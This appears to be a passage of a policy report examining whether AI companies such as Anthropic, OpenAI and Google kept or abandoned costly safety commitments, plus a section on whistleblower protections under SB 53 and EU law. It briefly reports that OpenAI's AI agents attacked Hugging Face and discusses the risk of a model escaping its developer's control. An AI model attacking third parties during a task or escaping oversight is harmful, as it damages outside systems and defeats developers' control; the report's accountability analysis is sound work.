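Anthropic's best defence is that it changed the policy openly. It said it had rejected the option of keeping the pledge but defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was sure to pass, because this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. It published its reasons, kept the old versions online and logged each change. Outsiders who disagree with the decision can use these documents to challenge it, which they could not do if Anthropic had quietly lowered its standards. This is good evidence that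 the company's leaders are candid about their rules. But a promise to stop is only valuable if it applies when the company would rather continue, so this openness doesn't help people who took jobs at Anthropic, or argued for it in public, because they thought the pledge would hold.

### When the old pledge would have applied

The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 2026. Some strengthened the policy and others weakened it.

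| Version | Stricter | Looser or narrower |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | States that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Makes clear that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to reach the automated research threshold |
| 3.2 (29 April) | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | |
| 3.3 (26 May) | The threshold for new biological weapons covers disasters comparable to Covid-19, not only far worse ones | A model must replace scarce experts, not just help a team significantly |
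| 3.4 (8 July) | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a risk report | The automated research threshold excludes cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress is not accelerating; complete reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance |

Version 3.4 also contains a useful check. Both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if a major part of Anthropic's justification for going ahead is that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The trustees still can't block a change to the policy, but they can reject the excuse that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to make.

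METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold for automated research by 15 July, a week after the company narrowed the threshold's definition, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what its current models could do.

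About eight and a half months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, it reached roughly the point at which keeping the pledge could have become burdensome. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required protection against theft by foreign states, and Anthropic had promised to specify the safeguards before training or deploying one. The comparison isn't exact, because the old threshold depended on what a model could do, while a forecast can be enough to meet the new one. Outsiders also don't know how good Anthropic's security is, so the company might have met the old standard. It might also have used the policy's exception for cases where rivals were careless.

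Reaching the threshold requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model above it. It also calls for the security and monitoring work that Anthropic had already planned, but does not oblige the company to stop. Anthropic has met some of its goals early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed a new system for finding ways around its safeguards on 6 October 2026, nearly three months ahead of schedule. The company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026)).

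Anthropic's leaders then voluntarily did some of what the old pledge might have required. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 30 November, he revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment work (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

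These steps fit better with the theory that Amodei and his colleagues dropped the pledge because they want to decide for themselves when to wait and for how long than with the theory that they were unwilling ever to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice, but adds that at other times it doesn't. Outsiders who trust Amodei's judgement have lost little from the rewrite, but those who wanted protection in case that judgement failed or someone else took over have lost a good deal.

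### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework as a draft in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. The framework graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower. These limits did not depend on what other companies did.

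By April 2025 OpenAI was under pressure to release models faster. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown in January that it could nearly match the best American models at a much lower price. The Financial Times reported on 11 April that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days.

On 15 April OpenAI published a new version, in which it wrote "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

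OpenAI announced the clause in the blog post that introduced the new version, but it was less open about another change. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, pointed out that the company's list of changes left out its decision to stop requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose.

The reasoning behind the clause is the same as Anthropic's. A safeguard on one company's model does little good if criminals can get the same help from another's. This argument is most convincing for misuse, since a terrorist needs only one unguarded model. It is much weaker for the danger that a model escapes its developer's control, because a second model that might escape adds to the risk however badly the first company behaves.

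Critics can also object that the clause ties OpenAI's standards to those of its least careful competitor. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than that competitor, but this could mean very little if the competitor has almost no safeguards. The main constraint is therefore the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. On paper, the clause is still stricter than Anthropic's earlier footnote, which didn't include a promise to remain safer than the rival.

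OpenAI added the clause about three months before it treated any model as having "High" capability under the framework, so it wrote the exception before it needed one. That is better than inventing an exception in the week of a release, as OpenAI arguably did when it reinterpreted its rules for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The clause shows that OpenAI's leaders want to be free to respond to rivals and are willing to admit it. They have promised to say publicly if they invoke it, which would make it easier to judge whether they use that freedom responsibly.

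OpenAI retreated in a different way in May 2026, when it kept its Preparedness Framework but published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework, and a company that feared another such complaint would naturally give the state fewer promises to enforce.

OpenAI may have an innocent reason for keeping a second framework. California defines catastrophic risk in its own way, so a company may want one document to comply with the statute and another to describe everything it does. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and it states in its RSP that it handles legal requirements in other documents. A second framework is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's leaders are less sincere than Anthropic's. The omissions from each company's enforceable document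 would be better evidence.

### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a researcher, led it. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Compute is the computing power of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models.

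This promise looked unusually good. It included a number, a starting date and a deadline, and it concerned chips, which every group inside an AI company wants more of. Chips used for research on future dangers can't serve paying customers or train the next product, and demand for ChatGPT was growing quickly.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. OpenAI also did not specify how much it would supply each year. If it had secured 100 units, it would have owed the team 20, and it could have supplied five a year for four years, or one a year for three years and 17 in the fourth. A team that had received one unit after ten months could not have proved a breach, even if it had no realistic prospect of getting the rest.

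Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20%. Most of these sources were anonymous and some may have been resentful, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name and had little to gain from it.

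OpenAI never announced that it was dropping its promise to give the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so it never had to give a reason. When it disbanded the team, it said it would integrate the work more deeply across its research. Sam Altman told Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do, but he did not say what had happened to the 20%.

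Internal politics may be part of the explanation. Sutskever, the team's most senior advocate, lost his board seat after the failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023, which left him with little influence. OpenAI may also have expected to have more spare chips than it did. Neither explanation does much to excuse the leaders, because reserving a share in advance is meant to protect the work when its advocates are weak and chips are scarce.

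Of the four cases, this one reflects worst on the leaders concerned. They made the promise in public, and it won them credit and recruits. Keeping it became expensive almost at once, and the available evidence suggests they chose not to keep it. If the reports were wrong, they could have corrected them at any time by publishing a figure. Anyone who makes a similar pledge could avoid the problem by stating the amount promised for each year and letting an outsider see the records of chip use.

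### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's pledge lasted the longest, and its employees were largely responsible for it. In 2018 thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI Principles that listed applications Google would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

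Pichai said that Google would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The pledge was therefore narrower than many people remember, and the words "principal purpose" left room for software with many uses, including helping an army choose its targets. The pledge still restricted Google. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with the principles.

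By early 2025 the rest of the industry had moved towards military work and was ready to take the business that Google was giving up. OpenAI had removed a general ban on military use from its policies and formed a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its AI principles with a shorter set, in which a general promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights replaced the list of forbidden applications. James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, introduced the new version in a blog post. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to protect people and support national security.

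Google's post on the day of the change did not mention that the company had removed the weapons pledge. Journalists found out by comparing the new page with the old one, so in a commitment record this change belongs under "silently revised" despite the post. Google gave reasons for working with democratic governments, which the old principles already allowed, but did not explain why it needed to be free to build weapons.

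Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, told Bloomberg that the company would probably now work directly on technology that can kill people. Her concern gained some support in July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million for advanced AI and gave similar ones to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. These contracts don't show that Google is building weapons. Someone who believes that democracies need strong armies may also think Google's old pledge was a mistake from the start.

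Hassabis's part in the change suggests that a founder's intentions can guarantee little. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he said the two companies had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Eleven years later he signed the post that accompanied the end of a much narrower restriction. He may have changed his mind as the world became more dangerous, or he may have had no real choice, since Google had refused DeepMind the legal independence it wanted. Outsiders can't tell which, and in either case they can no longer rely on the pledge.

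Google's employees had once made the pledge hard to break. In 2018 they forced the company to give up a Pentagon contract, but by 2025 they had lost much of their influence and could do little more than complain on internal message boards. Google had dismissed about 50 people in April 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

### How the four promises compare

| Promise | How long it lasted | Who outside management could object | Had it begun to cost the company anything? | How the company announced the change |
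|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | 2 years 5 months | The board had to approve; the trust had to be consulted but had no veto | Probably little, but it might have within a year | Openly, with reasons |
| OpenAI: limits that ignore what rivals do | 1 year 4 months | Nobody outside OpenAI | Probably not much | Openly, though the list of changes was incomplete |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power | About 10 months | Nobody | Yes, from the start | Not at all |
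| Google: no weapons | 6 years 8 months | Nobody, though employees could protest | Yes, from 2018 | It published the new text without mentioning the removal |

Nobody outside these companies could veto any of the four changes, whereas two attorneys general had the power to keep OpenAI under its nonprofit's control. Anthropic's trust came closest to having a veto, but the company needed only its advice to weaken the policy. A small change to the text, requiring the trust's consent, would let it block such changes.

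The two companies that revised their promises early, before much was at stake, did so openly and gave reasons. The two promises that were already expensive to keep ended with no announcement or a misleading one. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but an obvious explanation is that a company can present an early change as prudent planning, while a late one looks like a retreat for money. Investigators who want to catch late changes should watch the promises that are already expensive to keep, and save the pages that contain them more often than other pages.

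How long a promise lasted is a poor measure of how sincerely leaders made it. Google's weapons pledge lasted more than six years partly because weapons were a small business for a company that earned most of its money from advertising. OpenAI's computing pledge failed within a year because its other teams wanted the same computing power every day. It would be fairer to compare how much each company gave up before it changed course. By that standard, Google's leaders did better than the way they ended the pledge suggests, because they lost a chance at a $10 billion contract.

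This section includes only promises that companies weakened or dropped, so its four cases can't show how often leaders break expensive promises. To estimate that, an investigator would also have to count the expensive promises that leaders kept.

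## Promises that companies kept at a cost

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of Anthropic's mission will come if the public benefit "becomes costly". The same is true of any promise, because even an insincere leader has little reason to break one that requires no sacrifice.

An outsider should estimate the cost of a promise from what the leaders expected to lose when they decided to keep it. A decision that later proves profitable was still a sacrifice if they had no reason to expect the profit. The outsider should then subtract any gains the leaders expected, such as business from customers who would admire the decision, and compare the result with the size of the company. Losing $100 million a year could bankrupt a start-up, but it was less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in February 2026.

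### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.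 He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), where he also stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

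The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might expose the government to sabotage or failure. According to PPC Land (2026), Anthropic knows of no earlier case in which the government applied the label to an American company.

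### Two court rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law dating from 2010 | A broader supply chain security law from 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails, even with good motives |
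| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The court set aside the designation and blocked the wider bans | The designation stands |

The two courts agree more than their rulings suggest. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with how the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, applied the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The courts disagree about the government's motive. Lin pointed out that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". She thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

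Both rulings remained in effect after September, so the wider bans were blocked but the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

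### The government's case

An army needs to know its equipment will work during an operation, and there is a good argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Michael claimed that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said officials would need to call the company in real time for an exception to its rules. He was also worried because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the two purposes (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic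 as a Supply-Chain Risk*), so the dispute was mostly about who decides how the military may use it.

The technical part of the government's case is weaker. Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon can test each new version before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The appeals court replied that Anthropic still shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever.

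An outsider can learn something about Anthropic's leaders without deciding who was right. The appeals court wrote that it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but it made no finding about them because Anthropic's motives were irrelevant under the 2018 law.

### What the refusal cost

Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. In September it was about to move the last of its classified work, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted the company with worries.

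Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and it says the designation has cost it billions (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). But in March, Amodei told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Anthropic had reason to stress the damage in court and play it down to customers, so neither statement is a neutral estimate. Lin also suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March, less than a month after they began.

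The refusal also brought in users. Claude rose from about 42nd place among free iPhone apps in early February to first on 28 February, according to KQ2. Sensor Tower (2026) found that the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT jumped by 295% that day, after OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The following week, more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude (Fortune, 2026). Some of them may have come because of recent product updates or Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisement, and many probably paid nothing. Anthropic's annualised revenue, a projection of its current sales over a full year, rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion within months, according to Particle News. The dispute didn't cripple the company, but nobody knows how fast it would have grown without it.

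Amodei could not have known most of this on 26 February. Suppose, for illustration, that he saw a 50% chance that the government would carry out its threats, at a cost of $3 billion in the first year. Suppose he also expected to lose $0.1 billion a year from the existing agreement and to gain $0.5 billion from new customers. The expected cost would be

0.5 × $3 billion + $0.1 billion − $0.5 billion = $1.1 billion,

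or about 8% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time. He would have had to expect $1.6 billion from new customers for the refusal to look free. That seems unlikely, although an outsider who thinks Hegseth was obviously bluffing would get a much lower figure.

### Conviction, reputation or staff

Amodei may simply have believed what he said. The two restrictions had been in Anthropic's military terms from the start, long before they caused trouble, and he gave Michael much the same reasons in private that he later gave in public.

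In the memo justifying the designation, Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its "own public relations". Anthropic markets itself as the responsible lab, and giving in would have damaged that image shortly before it sold shares to the public. If Lin is right that the government was mainly punishing Anthropic's public criticism, the company could have kept its promise with less punishment by refusing in private. Leaders might speak out anyway because they want a public debate or the credit.

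OpenAI's behaviour is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic's refusal was just good business. Sam Altman supported Anthropic's position and then signed a deal with the Pentagon, which led some users to accuse OpenAI of opportunism (Fortune (2026)). If refusal had been an obvious way to win customers, OpenAI could have refused too. The comparison is imperfect, because Hegseth had not threatened OpenAI, and OpenAI said its deal included safeguards, though Amodei called them "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

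The need to keep staff is harder to rule out as a motive. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so researchers at rival labs evidently cared about the dispute, and Google's staff had forced the company to give up a Pentagon contract in 2018. A chief executive who was indifferent to autonomous weapons might still have refused in order to keep his best researchers. The question would be easier to settle with messages from before the refusal in which executives estimated how many people would resign.

 

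Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in the same week as the refusal, so the refusal doesn't prove that it will keep its other promises. Outsiders also can't confirm that the two restrictions held in practice, because they were only contract terms and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company paused some training and testing, and promised new safeguards. Four weeks earlier, it had disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face.

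OpenAI's own rules required roughly this. Under its Preparedness Framework, it must stop developing a model further once it assesses the model as Critical. Two facts still count in OpenAI's favour. It acted slightly before the rule clearly applied, since it had made only a preliminary assessment by 18 August and did not formally classify Astra until 1 September. It also faced no penalty under SB 53 for ignoring the rule, because it had left the rule out of the narrower framework that California can enforce.

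However, OpenAI had also promised to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and it had not yet written the safeguards such a model would need. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising them for Astra. Without a written standard, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had done enough when it restarted its largest training run on 28 August, though that run may not have been for Astra.

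Public pressure probably explains much of the slowdown. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests within days of the server crash in early July, and it slowed down only after the attack became public. But its staff also understood the danger much better by August.

OpenAI has not said how much the delay set it back. The pause lasted at least ten days from the announcement, which is about a ninth of a three-month lead over a competitor. OpenAI probably lost less than that, because it paused only some of its work and could have used the idle chips for something else. A second attack on another company might have set OpenAI back far more than ten days, so even leaders who cared only about money had good reason to wait. The slowdown is therefore much weaker evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's refusal.

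### Finished models that companies held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work instead of releasing it to everyone. It still had not released Mythos widely when it filed confidentially for its stock market listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. The decision looks more voluntary than OpenAI's slowdown in two respects. Anthropic had removed the automatic pause from its safety framework six weeks before the announcement, and it was not responding to a public scandal.

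The cost is harder to establish. Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos, its most capable model, but it was already short of computing power, so selling the model widely might have left less for its existing customers. It also had something to gain from the government, because it was fighting its designation in court at the time. It briefed officials on Mythos and offered free help with security, and on 17 April Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House. Even a leader with no fear of misuse might have wanted to share the model with officials first.

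Meta made a smaller sacrifice in an earlier case. In June 2023 it announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording, but withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. Meta was releasing many of its other models at the time, so this was an exception to its usual practice. But it had no large business selling synthetic speech, and a wave of fraud using its software would have been embarrassing. Because Meta's leaders gave up little, the decision is weak evidence of what they would do with a model central to the company's profits.

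### The founders' pledge to give away their shares

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company, but they have not yet fulfilled the pledge. Ortutay describes it as 80% of their wealth, which would be harder to check because outsiders can't see a founder's other assets.

Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, so giving away 80% would mean giving away about 192 million. At an illustrative price of $59 a share, which values Anthropic at $1 trillion, each would give away about $11.3 billion and keep about $2.8 billion. Giving away that much would be good evidence that a founder is not mainly interested in money. A promise to do so is much weaker evidence, because it earns goodwill immediately and the founder can delay giving the shares away.

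A promise to make a gift is usually hard to enforce under American law, although courts sometimes enforce a written pledge to a particular charity. An investigator should therefore look for a signed agreement, a named recipient and a deadline. Without these, a founder could back out and face only embarrassment.

The listing makes the gifts easier to track. Directors and senior executives of a listed American company must report gifts of its shares within two business days, so outsiders can closely follow Dario and Daniela Amodei's gifts. Co-founders who hold neither position may not have to report theirs. A founder can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that legally owns the money but lets the donor recommend where it goes. The fund may not spend the money for years, and the public may never learn which grants the founder recommended.

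The seven founders will have the same control over Anthropic even if they all keep the pledge, because they are not giving away the single Class F share that carries their majority. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how that share votes. The pledge is therefore evidence about whether the founders are greedy, but not about whether they want power. It also may not remove the financial incentive to race ahead, because a founder who wants to fund good causes can give more if the share price rises.

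### How publicity distorts the record

Companies have an incentive to announce the expensive promises they keep and say nothing about the ones they break. If Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon during private talks in December 2025, the public might never have known about the dispute. The company did give up most of its other restrictions on military use, which received far less attention than the two it kept.

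Suppose labs made 20 promises that were expensive to keep, kept 8 and broke 12. If the public heard about 7 of the kept promises and 4 of the broken ones, labs would appear to have kept 64% of their promises when they had actually kept 40%. Good conduct can also go unreported. The public learned only through a lawsuit about the delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had requested.

Investigators can reduce this distortion by choosing the cases before they know the outcomes. For example, they could list every model that reaches a threshold in a lab's safety framework and every large contract that conflicts with one of its policies. They should keep cases with unknown outcomes on the list. In the example above, 9 of the 20 outcomes would be unknown, so investigators could conclude only that labs kept their promises in between 35% and 80% of the cases.

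## What employees can report and how they are protected

Employees often learn that a lab is breaking a promise long before outsiders do. They run the safety tests, read the incident reports and hear executives argue about release dates. The public learned mostly from insiders that OpenAI had not given its team for controlling advanced AI the computing power it had promised. An employee who reports a broken promise like this is a whistleblower, and may lose a job, a career in a small industry and shares worth millions.

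Suppose a researcher at a California lab learns that the lab is about to release a model after skipping part of the test for whether it can help with biological weapons. The researcher's concern may go through four stages before the public hears of it.

| Stage | Who receives the concern | What protects the researcher | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | A manager, or staff who investigate complaints | SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law | The company decides that nothing is wrong |
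| Board | Officers and directors | The same laws | Directors hear late, or believe the executives |
| Regulator | California's attorney general, a federal agency or the EU's AI Office | The same laws, securities law or EU law | Officials lack experts, time or a law to apply |
| Press | A journalist | Very little in the United States; EU law in some situations | The journalist can't confirm the story |

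### Inside the company

SB 53, the California law that makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks, also protects some of their staff. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, every employee can report a violation of SB 53, but only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken. LawAI finds it unclear who belongs to this group. If a lab skips a biological weapons test, the researcher who designed the test is almost certainly covered, but an engineer who hears about it over lunch may not be. The law also leaves out contractors and staff whose employment contracts fall under another state's or country's law.

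An earlier version of the bill was broader. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described it as protecting "employees", without this restriction, when they disclosed critical risks or false statements about how a company managed those risks.

Retaliation includes more than dismissal. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) lists demotion, cuts in pay or hours, harassment and transfer to an undesirable job. An employer who wants to silence someone may prefer a transfer to a dismissal, because a transfer attracts less attention and still removes the person's access to information.

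Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, SB 53 requires the company to update the whistleblower every month on its investigation. Every quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. A chief executive therefore can't lawfully keep a complaint from the whole board for long. But a company could release a model within those three months, and anonymity offers little protection if, for example, only three people knew that a test was skipped.

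Some staff try to warn people by publishing research instead, and a company can block that too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI until 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on those who wanted to publish work on the risks of advanced AI. He thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish.

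### Going to a regulator

A covered employee can also report directly to California's attorney general or a federal authority. The employee needs only "reasonable cause" to believe the information, so an honest mistake doesn't remove the protection. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that a company may not adopt or enforce a contract that prevents these disclosures.

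If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. An employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees, according to the California Legislature. Under the law as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, an injunction stays in force while the company appeals. That could keep a researcher in the job while a release is in dispute, which may help the public more than damages paid years later.

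Employees have no control over what happens to a report once the attorney general has it. Judging whether a skipped test mattered takes technical skill that few state lawyers have. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the attorney general's office was planning to hire an AI expert. They also cite research showing that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblowers seriously. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the public records law, so outsiders will see only the anonymised annual summary that the attorney general must publish from 2027.

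The European Union's whistleblower directive protects contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, and they normally have three months to tell the whistleblower what they have done about the report. If they punish someone who has reported a breach, they must prove that they acted for another reason. Each member country puts the directive into its own law, so the details vary.

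In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an encrypted online tool for reporting on the providers of those models. People with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously and in any official EU language. A researcher in San Francisco could also send a report, but would struggle to use European employment law against an American employer.

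American securities law is the only one of these regimes that pays whistleblowers. The SEC awards them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. A company, even a private one, may not use a contract to stop people from contacting the SEC. Staff can claim double back pay if their employer retaliates against them for reporting to the SEC, and a separate law protects staff of listed companies who report fraud internally. But these laws are about deceiving investors, so they would help the researcher if the lab had told investors that it ran the whole test, and probably not if it had told them nothing.

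### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations. A researcher who finds that a colleague has falsified a safety test has an easy case, because SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risks. But if a company runs every test in its framework and gets alarming results, its executives may still decide to release the model with weak safeguards that the framework allows. That decision could be far more dangerous than the falsified test and still be legal.

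SB 53 covers part of this gap by letting a covered employee report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even without a violation. But Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of harm above SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The employee must therefore forecast the harm, often with a fraction of the relevant information, and may have to defend that forecast in court. A danger to 30 people or a general fear that the company is moving too fast doesn't count. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Tech Policy Press compares such activity to the bomb tests in Nevada, which were legal but did lasting harm to people's health.

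The gap is smaller in Europe because some reckless decisions that would be lawful in California violate the AI Act's duty to reduce large-scale risks.

A federal bill would go further than SB 53. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, staff could report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, with no minimum number of deaths. They could also report security lapses that might let someone steal the technology. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* adds that a whistleblower who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, and 22 groups endorsed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was referred to a committee the day it was introduced and had not moved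 further by June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, senators will have to introduce it again.

### Going to the press

An employee who has tried the other routes may turn to a journalist, but none of the American laws above is written to protect someone who does. SB 53 lists who may receive a report, and journalists aren't on the list. Federal trade secret law lets employees confide a secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not to a newspaper. The EU directive does protect people who go public about a breach if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

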